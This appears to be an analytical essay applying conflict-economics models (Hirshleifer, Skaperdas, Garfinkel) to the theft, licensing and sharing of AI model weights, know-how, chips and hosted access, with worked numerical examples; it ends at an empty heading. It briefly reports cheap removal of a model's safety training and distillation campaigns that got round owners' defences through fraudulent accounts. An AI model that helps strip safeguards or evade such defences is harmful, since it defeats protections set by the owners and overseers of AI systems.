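# Negotiated AI technology transfer versus theft under the threat of appropriation

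## AI capabilities as something to steal, buy or share

An AI capability is something a computer system can do, such as writing software, finding security holes or planning an experiment. Building the most advanced capabilities takes a lot of money, scarce chips and skilled people, and a party that lacks these can try to take what another has built. In this section, the *owner* is the party that holds the capability, and the *rival* is the party that could steal it, buy it or gain access to it. Either may be a state or a company. The owner has to decide how much to spend on keeping the rival out, and whether it would do better to sell or share something on agreed terms. The rival weighs the price of a deal against the cost of a theft and its odds of success.

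Economists who study conflict have modelled choices of this kind for decades, but they built the core models for land, output and arms, not computer files. The results may not apply to AI, so they need to be tested against the technology's peculiarities and the record of past deals.

### Production or appropriation

Hirshleifer, the economist who did most to start the field, writes in his collected papers, *The Dark Side of the Force*, that people can make a living in two ways. They can produce and exchange goods, or they can go after a larger share of what others produce. *Appropriation* is taking what another has produced instead of producing or buying it. Production adds to total wealth, while appropriation only moves wealth around, minus whatever is wasted in the struggle.

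Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, credited Hirshleifer with the first paper on the topic, in 1988. Three months later, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, instead credited Trygve Haavelmo, who had modelled the choice between production and appropriation in 1954. Haavelmo's model had no discernible effect on other economists, who built on work that began with Hirshleifer.

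In his 1988 model, each side splits its resources between production and fighting. The resources both sides put into production generate a joint income. Their fighting efforts determine their relative strength, which determines how that income is divided between them.

Suppose that two sides have 100 units each to divide between production and fighting, that each unit put into production yields one unit of income, and that each side's share of the joint income equals its share of the total fighting effort. If both limit their fighting effort to 10, the joint income is 180 and each gets 90. Either side could then raise its effort to 35 and get about 121, leaving the other with about 34. The other side would respond, and the process would stop when each put 50 into fighting and got 50 in income. At that point, either side would lose by cutting back alone. The waste of half of all resources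 results from using very simple formulas in which all income is contested, but the incentive to depart from the better outcome is more general.

Fighting effort is usually called *arming*, meaning spending that improves a side's outcome if there is conflict. In AI theft, arming is intrusion and espionage for the rival and security for the owner. A *contest success function* converts both sides' arming into each side's chance of winning. In its simplest form, a side's chance is its own arming divided by total arming, so a side with 30 units against 10 wins three times in four. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such a function from data, which is a reason for caution when a model yields a precise-looking number.

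*Conflict* is what happens if the sides don't reach an agreement, and the *threat point* is what each side expects to get from it. War usually destroys part of the prize, and the *surviving share* is the fraction that remains. A *settlement* is an agreed division that leaves both sides able to fight or steal. In Skaperdas's version, the sides arm first and only then choose between fighting and bargaining, so their arms shape the deal even if nobody uses them. Hirshleifer privately called this "armed peace".

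In these models, the two sides don't agree to disarm because no higher authority can enforce the contract. This fairly describes two governments, but the models fit two companies under the same courts less well, since the owner can sue. A deal that both sides want can also fail because one side would later gain by breaking it and nothing can hold that side to it. Economists call this a *commitment problem*.

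### What can change hands

"AI technology" covers several things, and they behave very differently once they have moved.

| What moves | Can the rival copy it? | Can the owner take it back? | Can the owner cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, exactly | No | Only later versions |
| Training know-how | Yes, with skilled people | No | Only later know-how |
| Outputs usable for distillation | Yes, and they yield a partial copy of the model | No | Yes, if the owner can spot the user |
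| Hosted access | No, though the answers can be saved | Nothing has left | Yes |
| AI chips | Not without a chip industry | Rarely, after delivery | Further deliveries and support |

*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The owner still has the original after a theft, so the theft may go unnoticed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes openly published weights as spreading quickly and irreversibly, beyond central monitoring. A thief would presumably guard its copy more closely, but the owner still couldn't recall it.

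Restrictions trained into a model's weights are also weak. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an early Meta model, for under $200 of computing. An owner that hands over the weights is therefore relying on the recipient to leave the restrictions in place.

*Training know-how* is the knowledge of how to build such a model, including which data and methods to use and which plausible ideas failed. It is held in documents and in people's heads, and it spreads through publication, hiring and espionage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a theoretical study of pauses in AI development, models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap to the leader each month. When the follower is six months behind, diffusion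 accounts for 81% of its initial progress. Gan derived that share from assumed lag and catch-up times rather than measuring it. If the true share is close to that, an owner that protects its weights but not its know-how leaves open the main way followers catch up. Know-how does become outdated, however, and the owner can still keep newer know-how secret.

*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another so that the first acquires some of the second's abilities. Just Security, a law and policy site, calls it a well-established and often legitimate technique, and distinguishes it from campaigns that came to light in February 2026, in which users relied on fraudulent accounts and got round the owners' defences. Closing an account prevents the user from collecting more outputs through it, but the user keeps those already collected. How much ability a model gains this way is hard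 to measure from outside, so the ability is hard to price and an owner can't easily say what it has lost.

With *hosted access*, the rival uses a model that stays on its owner's computers, usually through an API, an interface that lets outside programs send requests and receive answers. The owner can limit, monitor or end the use. But distillation uses those same answers to train an imitation, so an owner that sells access also sells some of the raw material for copying its model.

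AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run these AI models, differ from the other capabilities because they are physical objects. A chip can be in only one data centre at a time, which makes chips the closest thing here to the land and weapons of the original models. Inspectors can also count chips, as they would under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed US–China agreement, which Gan's paper sets out to test. Each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would also audit data centres.

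Retrieving chips from another country is hardly practical, but a supplier can stop further deliveries, and the effect grows with time. If installed computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a stock of chips equal to all of today's capacity would be one-sixteenth of total capacity in two years. Chips also matter to the theft of model weights, because a rival without enough chips cannot fully use the weights it steals. However, a government or chipmaker often controls the chips while someone else holds the model, so "the owner" may be two bargainers with different interests.

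### Licence, market access, free release and theft

A *voluntary licence* is a contract in which the owner grants use of its technology for payment, on terms about who may use it and for what, and which the owner could have refused without much harm to itself. Whether such a licence is a settlement in the sense of the conflict models depends on the buyer. A licence to a customer that could never have stolen the technology is ordinary trade. If the buyer could have stolen it, the price will tend to reflect that, even if neither side mentions it.

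The situation is different when a government lets a foreign firm sell in its market only if the firm hands technology to a local partner. Because the firm signs an agreement, the arrangement can look like a licence on paper. But the firm signs under the threat of losing sales in that market, and better security would not reduce that threat. A model in which the owner improves its terms by arming would misrepresent this case, unless "arming" includes things like finding other customers.

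An owner makes a *free release* when it publishes its weights for anyone to download. This involves no bargain, since nobody pays and the owner doesn't choose who receives the weights. Owners disagree about the practice. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* places Anthropic and OpenAI on the side of closed frontier models, and NVIDIA, Meta and the model-sharing company Hugging Face on the side of open ones. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it wanted the government to build the capacity to monitor them and to act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* stresses that once weights are out, the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them, which makes misuse of open models a shared international concern.

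Free releases still affect bargains over other models. A rival has little reason to pay for a capability, or to risk a break-in, if it can download something nearly as good. Every strong open model therefore lowers both the price an owner can charge for a slightly stronger closed model and the reward for stealing it.

*Theft* is acquisition without the owner's consent, and is the clearest case of appropriation. Distillation is harder to classify. A rival that opens accounts under false names and pays the list price for a model's answers has bought them, but has also broken the owner's terms of sale. This seems to count as appropriation, because the owner would have refused the sale had it known the purpose. But the owner did receive some payment, which is unusual in a theft, and an owner with thousands of customers may find it hard to tell the rival from a legitimate heavy user.

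### Intrusion and defence in place of war

Conflict usually means war in the original models, but over an AI model it will usually mean that somebody tries to break into a network and somebody else tries to stop them. Hirshleifer used the term broadly, counting strikes and lawsuits as conflict and calling warfare "a convenient metaphor" for strife in general. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) defines conflict as interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs that work against one another, and it includes crime and crime-fighting. Attempted theft and resistance to it easily fit that definition, although the formulas still need to be reinterpreted.

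An army can attack or defend, but security against theft only defends. The simplest contest success function gives equally armed sides equal chances. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a variant that favours one side, typically the defender, which fits theft better. Work on computer security departs further from the simplest function. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest over the probability of a breach, which has a baseline level before either side invests in AI. When the defender spends more, the attacker's return on its own AI also rises, because there is more defence to wear down. Security spending could therefore lead attackers to spend more.

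In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender first commits to a level of testing and repair. The attacker sees it and then decides how hard to search for a way in. An attack that is technically possible may not be worth the effort if the defender is likely to find the hole first, or to close it soon after the break-in. Skaperdas's model does not include this kind of deterrence by visible preparation, because both sides arm at the same moment. Attack and defence can overlap, however, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for detecting software vulnerabilities may also help malicious actors find them.

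*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* describes an attacker whose gain grows with the time that a security hole stays usable, so quick repair is worth paying for. This fits a rival that reads a laboratory's internal messages month after month, but it fits the theft of model weights poorly. Once the whole file has been stolen, closing the hole does nothing to protect that model, so an owner of weights has to spend on prevention.

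Standard models of war also assume that war ends the contest. *Causes of War*, a survey by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), makes this simplifying assumption by treating war as a costly lottery that ends the game, fought between two unitary actors over a perfectly divisible resource such as territory. An attempt to steal an AI model does not end the contest, because a rival whose intrusion fails can try again the next week, and one that succeeds gets only the current model, which the owner may surpass within a year.

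Skaperdas shows that the greater the losses from war relative to the prize, the wider the range of divisions that both sides would prefer to fighting. Copying a file destroys nothing, so the share of the prize that survives is close to one. A deal would save only the resources spent on the attempted theft and the losses from any retaliation. By this measure, AI looks like a poorer candidate for settlement than land. Skaperdas also gives reasons for settling that still apply to AI, including dislike of risk and the fact that many goods are worth more in combination. A thief gets no technical support, and weights that come with know-how and support are probably worth much more than weights alone.

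Model weights differ from the prize in settlement models mainly because they can be copied. Hirshleifer took it as basic to conflict theory that one party's gain must come at the expense of its rivals. A rival that steals weights leaves the owner with a working model but ends the owner's exclusive control of it. A company may lose some customers as a result, and a state may lose a military lead. Economists have also written about the theft of ideas, as in *Inventors and Pirates* (Grossman 2005), but the settlement models assume a prize that the two sides divide, with shares that add to one. Both sides can end up with a full copy of the weights, so they have to bargain over the value of the owner's lead.

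## How two armed sides reach a settlement

The basic settlement model, from Garfinkel and Skaperdas's *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000), concerns an ordinary prize and leaves out copying. Both sides are fully informed. Each knows the other's resources, how arms affect the odds and how much a fight would destroy. The paper is mainly about how the future changes the result, but its one-period version already explains why two enemies who expect to agree on a division go on arming.

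### Arms, output and the division

Two sides, A and B, each start with R units of resources. A turns *a* units into arms and B turns *b*. Each remaining unit becomes one unit of output, so total output is Y = 2R − a − b. All of it is open to capture, including what a side produced itself. Once armed, the two sides either fight or agree on how to divide the output. A's chance of winning a fight is p = a/(a + b), and B's is 1 − p. The winner takes φY, where φ is the share of output that survives the fight.

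A can therefore expect pφY from a fight, and it does at least as well with any agreed share of φp or more. B needs a share of at least φ(1 − p). These minimum shares add up to φ, which is below one because conflict destroys some of the output. Meeting both leaves a fraction 1 − φ of the output, so an acceptable division always exists, however the two sides have armed.

Suppose φ is 0.7. If A and B have equal arms, each will accept any share of at least 35% of the output, and every division between 35:65 and 65:35 is at least as good as fighting for both. If A has three times B's arms, A's minimum share rises to 52.5% and its maximum to 82.5%. The range shifts with the balance of arms but stays 30 points wide.

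The sides still need a rule for picking one division from the range. The simplest rule gives each side its minimum demand and splits the remainder equally, so A's share is φp + (1 − φ)/2. Skaperdas notes that all the standard symmetric solutions in bargaining theory lead to this division when both sides are indifferent to risk and a unit is worth the same to each.

Both sides arm because arms raise their minimum demands. Consider one extra unit for A when the two have equal arms. It raises A's winning chance by 1/(4a), and so raises A's agreed share by φ/(4a). The cost is the unit of output that A no longer produces, but A would have kept only half of that unit. A stops arming when the gain equals the cost:

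φY/(4a) = 1/2

When both sides hold equal arms, Y is 2(R − a). If they settle, each side therefore arms with φR/(1 + φ) and ends up with R/(1 + φ). If they fight, each side arms with R/2 and can expect φR/2. The level of arms in a conflict doesn't depend on φ because destruction reduces the gain from an extra unit of arms and the value of the lost output in the same proportion.

In this example, each side has 100 units and φ is still 0.7. If they expect to fight, each puts 50 into arms, and together they produce 100 with the rest. The fight destroys 30 of that, so each can expect 35. If they expect to settle, each puts about 41.2 into arms and receives about 58.8. Each side therefore gains about 23.8 units by settling, 15 from avoiding the destruction and 8.8 from arming less.

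If neither side had arms, each would have 100 units. But if A then built a single unit of arms, it would be certain to win a fight, so its agreed share would rise to 85% of the remaining 199 units, or about 169, leaving B with about 30. Only an enforceable limit on arms could prevent this, and a state is unlikely to let a rival verify how many hackers it has.

| Surviving share (φ) | Arming, conflict | Payoff, conflict | Arming, settlement | Payoff, settlement |
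|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 23.1 | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 35 | 41.2 | 58.8 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 47.5 | 48.7 | 51.3 |

Settlements are better when conflict is more destructive. If a fight would ruin most of the prize, threatening to fight gives a side little leverage, so arms have little effect on how the prize is divided and both sides build fewer of them. At φ = 0.95, by contrast, settling gives each side only 3.8 units more than fighting does, and arming hardly falls. Of the four rows, this one is closest to the theft of model weights.

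### A fixed prize and the weight of threats

An owner and a rival usually contest one existing asset, such as a trained model, rather than their entire output, and they pay for intrusion and security out of other budgets. Skaperdas has a version of the conflict model that is closer to this, in which the prize has a fixed value T and each side keeps whatever resources it doesn't spend on arms.

This version also allows for different rules of division. A's share of the prize is

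wp + (1 − w)/2

where *w*, the *threat weight*, measures how strongly the division follows relative arming. At w = 0 the sides split the prize equally whatever arms they have. At w = 1 each side's share equals its chance of winning. Halving the surplus, as in the model above, corresponds to w = φ. The weight can also stand for uncertainty about the rule. If both sides see a 70% chance that the talks will follow strength and a 30% chance of an equal split, they arm as they would at w = 0.7.

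An extra unit of arms now costs one unit. When both sides have equal arms, the extra unit raises A's share by w/(4a), so each side stops arming at wT/4. Each gets half the prize minus the cost of its arms, or (2 − w)T/4. In a conflict only φT survives, so each side arms with φT/4, and its expected payoff after paying for its arms is also φT/4. The table shows the results for T = 100.

| Outcome | Arming, each side | Payoff from the prize, each side |
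|---|---|---|
| Settlement, w = 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Settlement, w = 0.7 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Settlement, w = 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Conflict, φ = 0.7 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

At w = 1, settlement takes more arming than conflict does, 25 units against 17.5, and the same is true whenever w exceeds φ. Fighting destroys part of the prize, so each side has less reason to arm than under a settlement, which divides the prize whole. Settlement doesn't take more arming in the model where all output is contestable, because there destruction also reduces the cost of arming. Part of the output that a side gives up to build arms would have been lost in the fight anyway. In the fixed-prize model, the arms come out of a safe budget, so destruction doesn't reduce their cost.

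A settlement can therefore coexist with heavy spending on hackers and security, perhaps heavier than before the talks. Both sides would still be better off, with 25 units each instead of 17.5, so high spending alone would not show that the deal had failed. Conflict would leave them better off only if w exceeded 2 − φ, which is 1.3 here. That would require a side's share to respond to arms more strongly than its chance of winning does, and Skaperdas treats so high a weight as abnormal.

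Nobody has measured w for dealings over AI. An owner that sells access to its model at one published price in effect gives threats a low weight, because a buyer with better hackers gets no discount. Threats probably count for more in private talks between two governments that know of each other's espionage.

The zero-arming row assumes that both sides keep to the equal split whatever happens. If B has no arms, A could build a few, refuse the split and seize the 70 units that survive, which is more than the 50 it would get by settling. By the same formulas, when φ = 0.7, w must be at least about 0.08 for neither side to gain from arming for a fight, which means about two units of arms each. At φ = 0.95 the minimum weight is about 0.56, and it approaches one as φ does. A custom of ignoring threats can therefore reduce arming a lot when fighting is ruinous, but very little when seizing the prize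 leaves it almost undamaged, unless something outside the model, such as the prospect of future dealings, makes both sides respect the custom.

Skaperdas relates his model to two schools of international relations: "realists", who hold that military power largely determines how states fare, and "constructivists", who stress shared norms. In the model, both matter. Military power limits which divisions the sides will accept, but many divisions usually remain, and a norm can settle which one they choose. Two norms can lead to very different amounts of waste even if the sides' relative strength is the same under both.

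### Bargaining rules that reward arming less

The weight w is a convenient shorthand, but the standard rules of bargaining theory don't include one. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, worked out how much arming three of these rules would cause. In their model, two sides contest a piece of land, and each divides its labour between making arms and working whatever land it ends up with. A fight destroys nothing, but the sides still prefer to settle because each extra acre adds less to output than the one before, so half the land for certain yields more on average than an even chance of all or nothing.

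The rules differ in their starting points. *Split-the-surplus* starts from the threat point, which is what each side could expect from a fight, and gives both sides the same gain over it. *Equal sacrifice* starts from each side's ideal payoff, which is the most it could get while leaving the other no worse off than in a fight, and has both sides give up the same amount. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky* rule uses both points and gives each side the same fraction of the gap between its threat-point payoff and its ideal payoff.

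The rules can produce quite different settlements. Suppose all the land is contested, its output is proportional to the square root of its area, and A's arms give it a 75% chance of winning. Split-the-surplus gives A about 83% of the land, Kalai–Smorodinsky about 76% and equal sacrifice about 71%. A's share under split-the-surplus exceeds its chance of winning because extra land adds less output for the side that already has more. A therefore needs a lot of extra land to match B's gain in output.

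With equal arms, all three rules would give each side half the land. But the more generously a rule rewards a lead in arms, the more both sides arm to try to get one. Anbarci and colleagues prove that identical sides arm most under split-the-surplus, less under Kalai–Smorodinsky and least under equal sacrifice. Payoffs run in the opposite order, because when both sides arm less, each has more labour left to work its half.

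The reason is that the two rules divide the loss from an extra gun differently. Under split-the-surplus, the side that builds the gun gets the whole benefit of a stronger threat, while the lost output shrinks the surplus for both sides. Under equal sacrifice, the gun directly lowers its owner's ideal payoff and helps the owner only indirectly, by lowering the rival's ideal payoff.

These results help explain diplomatic habits that can look hypocritical. Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces the threat of force, yet Japan maintains armed forces, and governments everywhere condemn threats while they arm. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that such statements help maintain a norm that reduces the influence of threats on bargaining, and that this norm saves resources even if everyone keeps some arms.

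However, the proof applies only to identical sides. In simulations with unequal sides, the ranking usually held, but when the differences were large enough, there was sometimes no rule that both sides preferred. An AI owner and its rival may well be that different, since the owner has the model and the rival may have little except the ability to steal it. Such a rival would have reason to resist a norm against threats, because its threat is its main source of bargaining power.

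### When part of the output is secure

In the models so far, either everything or one fixed prize has been open to capture. In *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018), a fraction κ of each side's output is secure, and the sides contest only the rest. The model takes this security as given, like the strength of a country's courts, and neither side spends resources on it. A settlement divides the contested output according to relative arming, which corresponds to w = 1.

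Under settlement, each side puts (1 − κ)S/4 into arms, where S is the two sides' combined resources and κ is the share of output that is secure, provided neither side runs out of resources. If each side has 100 units and no output is secure, each puts 50 units into arms. If half of output is secure, each puts in 25 and its payoff rises from 50 to 75, so better security helps both sides when their resources are equal.

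Better security of output can hurt the poorer of two unequal sides. If one side has 160 units of resources and the other 40, and a fifth of output is secure, both arm with 40 and end up with 72 and 48. If half is secure, both arm with only 25 and end up with 105 and 45. The richer side keeps more of what it produces. The poorer side, whose payoff came largely from its claim to the other's output, loses more from the smaller contested pool than it gains by arming less. By these formulas, better security hurts a side that holds less than a quarter of the combined resources. By the same logic, a rival far behind in AI would have little interest in a joint programme to make models harder to steal, even if joining were free.

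With partial security, the two sides can also once again arm less for a destructive conflict than for a settlement. If each side has 100 units, half of output is secure and 70% of the contested part survives a fight, each side spends about 20.6 units on arms for conflict and 25 for settlement. Both sides are still better off settling, with 75 units each compared with about 67.5.

That changes if the sides are unequal and a fight does extra damage to whatever the winner seizes from the loser. Garfinkel and Syropoulos suggest that goods may deteriorate while the victor carries them off. Suppose one side has 155 units and the other 45, a tenth of output is secure, and a fight destroys half of the contested output taken from the loser and nothing else. If both expect to settle, each arms with 45, and the richer side ends up with 60.5 and the poorer with 49.5. If both expect to fight, the richer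 side arms with about 42.6 and the poorer with about 31.7. The richer side's expected payoff is then about 72.7 and the poorer side's about 28.

The richer side prefers to fight, although fighting destroys output that a settlement would save. The poorer side would be fighting mostly for its opponent's goods, half of which would be ruined, so it arms much less. The richer side gains from facing a weaker opponent and loses little from the damage, because the poorer side has almost nothing to seize.

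A side may prefer fighting to settling only before the two sides arm. Once the arms exist, both would do better to settle. A side that wants to fight therefore has to commit to it early, and Garfinkel and Syropoulos mention public refusals to negotiate, limits on communication and the appointment of a hawk to run foreign policy. The poorer side can sometimes secure peace by handing over resources in advance, which makes the distribution so unequal that the richer side no longer gains from fighting. When security is high, however, the transfer required can be larger than the poorer side is willing to make.

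The case may matter for AI because weights stolen without the owner's know-how resemble goods that lose value in transit. An owner might then refuse all talks with a rival, reasoning that a rival that can expect only theft will invest less in hacking than one that expects its hacking skills to earn it a better licence. But the result depends on a fairly uneven distribution, low overall destruction and the rule of division. Garfinkel and Syropoulos acknowledge that their rule encourages more arming under settlement than the usual bargaining rules would.

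The model also has a simpler route to conflict. A settlement requires both sides to agree, but either side can start a fight alone, so a side that expects the other to fight loses nothing by choosing to fight too. Mutual suspicion can therefore sustain itself even if both sides would prefer peace, though in that case talking beforehand should be enough to avoid a fight.

### Reasons to settle when little is destroyed

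Stealing a file destroys little, so the case for settling over AI has to rest mostly on reasons other than avoiding destruction. Skaperdas derives several, each of which makes an agreed division better than a fight even when fighting destroys nothing (φ = 1).

*Risk aversion* is the most familiar reason to settle. A side that dislikes risk prefers half the prize for certain to an even chance of all or nothing, and the more it dislikes risk, the more it would give up for certainty. If the value it places on money rises with the square root of the amount, an even chance of winning 100 is worth the same to it as a certain 25, so two such sides would accept any division from 25:75 to 75:25.

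This probably applies to an owner whose business depends on one leading model, and to officials who would have to answer for a loss. It applies less well to a rival that can attempt theft repeatedly, because a hundred attempts on a dozen companies give a fairly predictable yield, even though each attempt is a gamble. Skaperdas knows of no evidence that political leaders dislike risk less than other people do, and doubts that a taste for gambling explains many wars. Even if one side enjoyed the gamble, a sufficiently cautious opponent could still offer it a division it preferred.

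*Diminishing returns* also favor division, as in the land model above. If the second thousand chips add less to what a laboratory can do than the first thousand, two laboratories get more from dividing a stock of chips than from a winner-take-all contest. This seems a reasonable assumption for many ordinary uses of AI. But the argument reverses if returns increase. Suppose the value of an AI lead rises with the square of its size, so that half a lead is worth only a quarter of a whole one. An even chance of the whole lead is then worth twice as much as half of it for certain, and no division of the lead itself will satisfy both sides. A government sees the contest this way if it believes the first country to reach some level of AI will gain a lasting military advantage. This belief is disputed, but holding it is enough to make a government refuse to share.

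*Complementarity*, where each of two things is worth more when combined with the other, looks like the strongest reason to settle over AI. Weights need chips to run on and engineers to adapt them, and an owner may want electricity, data or customers that a rival has. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, studied the same kind of gain in trade between countries. In their model, two countries contest a resource that each uses to make a different good, and they can trade afterwards only if they settle instead of fighting.

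The size of the gain depends on how easily one country's good can replace the other's. Suppose half the resource with trade is worth as much as all of it without trade, and each country has 100 units. If they expect war, each arms with 50 and has an expected payoff of 50. Under split-the-surplus, either each arms with 33.3 and gets about 133, or neither arms. Under *Nash bargaining*, where the division maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, each arms with 20 and gets 160. Under equal sacrifice, neither arms and each gets 200.

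Arming can fall to zero when gains from trade are this large because neither country wants everything. Even a country free to choose its own share would leave the other enough to trade with, so its ideal payoff doesn't depend on either side's threats. Equal sacrifice starts from these ideal payoffs, so arming more brings no advantage under that rule. With smaller gains from trade, all three rules lead to some arming, though less than in war.

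This argument assumes that war would end the trade, but theft ends cooperation only if the owner discovers it and cuts the rival off. A rival that expects to go undetected could steal the weights and keep buying chips or support from the same country. Complementarity is therefore a better reason to settle when the owner can detect theft and the rival can't get what it lacks elsewhere. A rival with its own chips and experienced researchers has less to lose from being cut off.

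A file of weights also raises the problem of *indivisibility*, since half the file is useless. Skaperdas argues that money usually solves this, because one side can buy the whole object from the other. He cites the political scientist Fearon on the American purchases of Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. An indivisible prize leads to conflict only if the parties lack money or a substitute for it, the buyer can't raise enough, or the holder won't sell at any price. AI companies and major governments can usually raise the money, but a government that regards a model as vital to national security may forbid its owner to sell it to a rival, whatever the price.

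## Why concern for future shares raises arming

The models so far end once the two sides have divided the prize, but most rivals meet again. A company that keeps one set of intruders out can expect more of them next year, and what either side gains now affects what it can build and defend later. In many models of conflict, the more the two sides care about the future, the more they arm, and beyond a certain point they stop settling at all. This contradicts the common view that long relationships restrain people because each side has more to lose from a quarrel.

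### Why today's arms pay twice

Political scientists call the effect of expected future dealings on present behavior the "shadow of the future", a phrase from Robert Axelrod's work on cooperation in the 1980s. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) built a model in which a longer shadow harms cooperation, because arms bring a side gains now and those gains also improve its position later.

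Waste in the model rises with the value the sides place on the future and the rate at which resources can grow, since both make the second payoff larger. It also rises with the size of the initial endowments and the effectiveness of conflict.

Effectiveness here means how much extra arms change a side's chance of winning. Economists often represent it by an exponent *m*, so that A's chance of winning is aᵐ/(aᵐ + bᵐ). The examples so far use m = 1. At m = 0.5, a side with three times its opponent's arms wins about 63% of the time instead of 75%, and in the one-period conflict over output each side's arming falls from 50 to about 33. In AI theft, *m* would depend on how models are guarded. If doubling the number of hackers barely improves a rival's chance of reaching the weights, the rival has little reason to hire more.

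The 1996 model doesn't distinguish fighting from settling, so it can show how much two rivals waste but not whether they would reach a deal. Garfinkel and Skaperdas made that distinction in their 2000 paper and found that concern for the future can lead rivals to arm more under a settlement and can also cause the settlement to break down.

### The two-period model

Garfinkel and Skaperdas add a second period to the model in which all output is open to capture. As before, each side starts with 100 units, arms, and then fights or settles. Each unit of output that a side wins counts towards its payoff and also yields *g* units of resources for the next period, where *g* is the *growth factor*. In that period, the sides arm and then fight or settle again.

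In the calculations below, a unit received next period counts as much as one received today. A side that cares less about later gains would multiply *g* by its *discount factor* δ, the value today of one unit received next period. Patience and growth therefore have the same effect in this model.

Solving the second period first is easier. Nothing follows it, so the sides settle as in the one-period model, and at φ = 0.7 they put about 41 of every 100 available units into arms. They arm equally and share the output equally even if one starts the period richer, provided the poorer side has enough resources for its half of the arms.

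Let Y be first-period output. If the sides settle, they share Y at once and start the next period with gY in resources, from which they produce gY/(1 + φ) after arming. If they fight, φY survives. The winner has that output now and gφY in resources next period. The loser has nothing left to arm with, so the winner can put all of its resources into production. With equal chances of winning, each side expects half the total either way, and both prefer to fight if

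φ(1 + g) > 1 + g/(1 + φ)

Suppose first-period output is 100 and each unit of it yields g = 3 units of resources in the next period. A fight destroys 30 units now and the 90 units they would have yielded. A settlement avoids both losses, but arms absorb about 123.5 of the 300 units available next period. Over the two periods, the fight leaves 280 units and the settlement about 276.5, so no division of the smaller total can make both sides prefer to settle. If they settled and could bind themselves not to arm next period, they would have 400.

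Arming rises well before settlement fails. A's minimum demand now includes its chance of owning the whole future, so it is pφ(1 + g)Y instead of pφY. When the two sides have equal arms, one more unit raises A's agreed payoff by φ(1 + g)Y/(4a). The cost to A is half of what that unit would have been worth to the two sides over both periods. A stops arming when

φ(1 + g)Y/(4a) = ½[1 + g/(1 + φ)]

Output is 2(R − a), so each side arms with

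a = R × φ(1 + g) / [φ(1 + g) + 1 + g/(1 + φ)]

The table gives the results for R = 100 and φ = 0.7. Payoffs cover both periods.

| Growth factor (g) | First-period arming, settlement | Payoff, settlement | Payoff, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 35 |
| 1 | 46.9 | 84.4 | 70 |
| 2 | 49.1 | 110.8 | 105 |
| 3 | 50.3 | 137.4 | 140 |

Sides that expect to fight arm with 50 in every row, because growth increases the gain from arms and their cost in the same proportion. At g = 1, both sides still prefer settlement, but first-period arming rises from 41.2 to 46.9 and the advantage over conflict falls from about 24 units to about 14. At g = 3, both sides prefer conflict. Their preference switches at a growth factor of about 2.68, where arming for a settlement also reaches 50.

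### Rivals with no last meeting

Skaperdas extended the fixed-prize version to an indefinite number of periods, with the prize yielding T in each. If the sides fight, the winner keeps the prize for good and never has to arm again, but it gets only φT a period because the damage is permanent. If they settle, they divide the full T every period but also arm every period to protect their bargaining positions.

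Each side's arming comes to φT/(4(1 − δ)), paid once in a war and repeatedly under settlement. With T = 100 and φ = 0.7, that is 17.5 when the future counts for nothing and about 29.2 when δ is 0.4. Both sides prefer war when

δ/(1 − δ) > 2(1 − φ)/φ

which at φ = 0.7 means a discount factor above about 0.46. The next table shows where settlement fails in both models.

| Surviving share (φ) | Two periods: settlement fails if g exceeds | Indefinite periods: settlement fails if δ exceeds |
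|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never fails | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 2.68 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

In the two-period model, a settlement holds whatever the growth factor if less than about 62% of output would survive a fight. In both models, a settlement is most fragile when fighting would destroy little, as in the theft of a file.

The thresholds are not very reliable. At δ = 0.9 and φ = 0.7, the formula implies that each side spends 175 units in every period to defend its share of a prize worth 100. This figure is absurdly high because the model assumes that arms last only one period and that a single fight settles everything permanently, which puts the whole future at stake each time the sides arm. McBride and Skaperdas have shown that conflict can still be worthwhile when a side must lose several battles before it drops out, so the direction of the effect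 seems more reliable than its size.

Skaperdas sees signs of this reasoning in wars that continued after both sides knew each other's strength. In the First World War, the hope of later dominance may explain why governments kept fighting after trench warfare had made the costs clear. Near the end of the Second World War, the United States did not accept the advantageous peace that Japan was seeking. The Allies remembered Germany's recovery after 1918 and wanted to prevent another. These cases don't isolate a single cause, and Skaperdas offers the argument to supplement other explanations of war.

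Lawsuits may be a closer parallel for AI companies. McBride and Skaperdas (2009) point out in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* that settling out of court may invite others to sue a firm just to extract a payment, while a court victory can deter them. An owner that sold a cheap licence to a known thief could face the same problem. Every other company able to attempt a break-in would see that a threat can win a cheap licence, so the owner might prefer a costly fight with the first thief even if a deal looked better when considered in isolation.

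### Two laboratory tests

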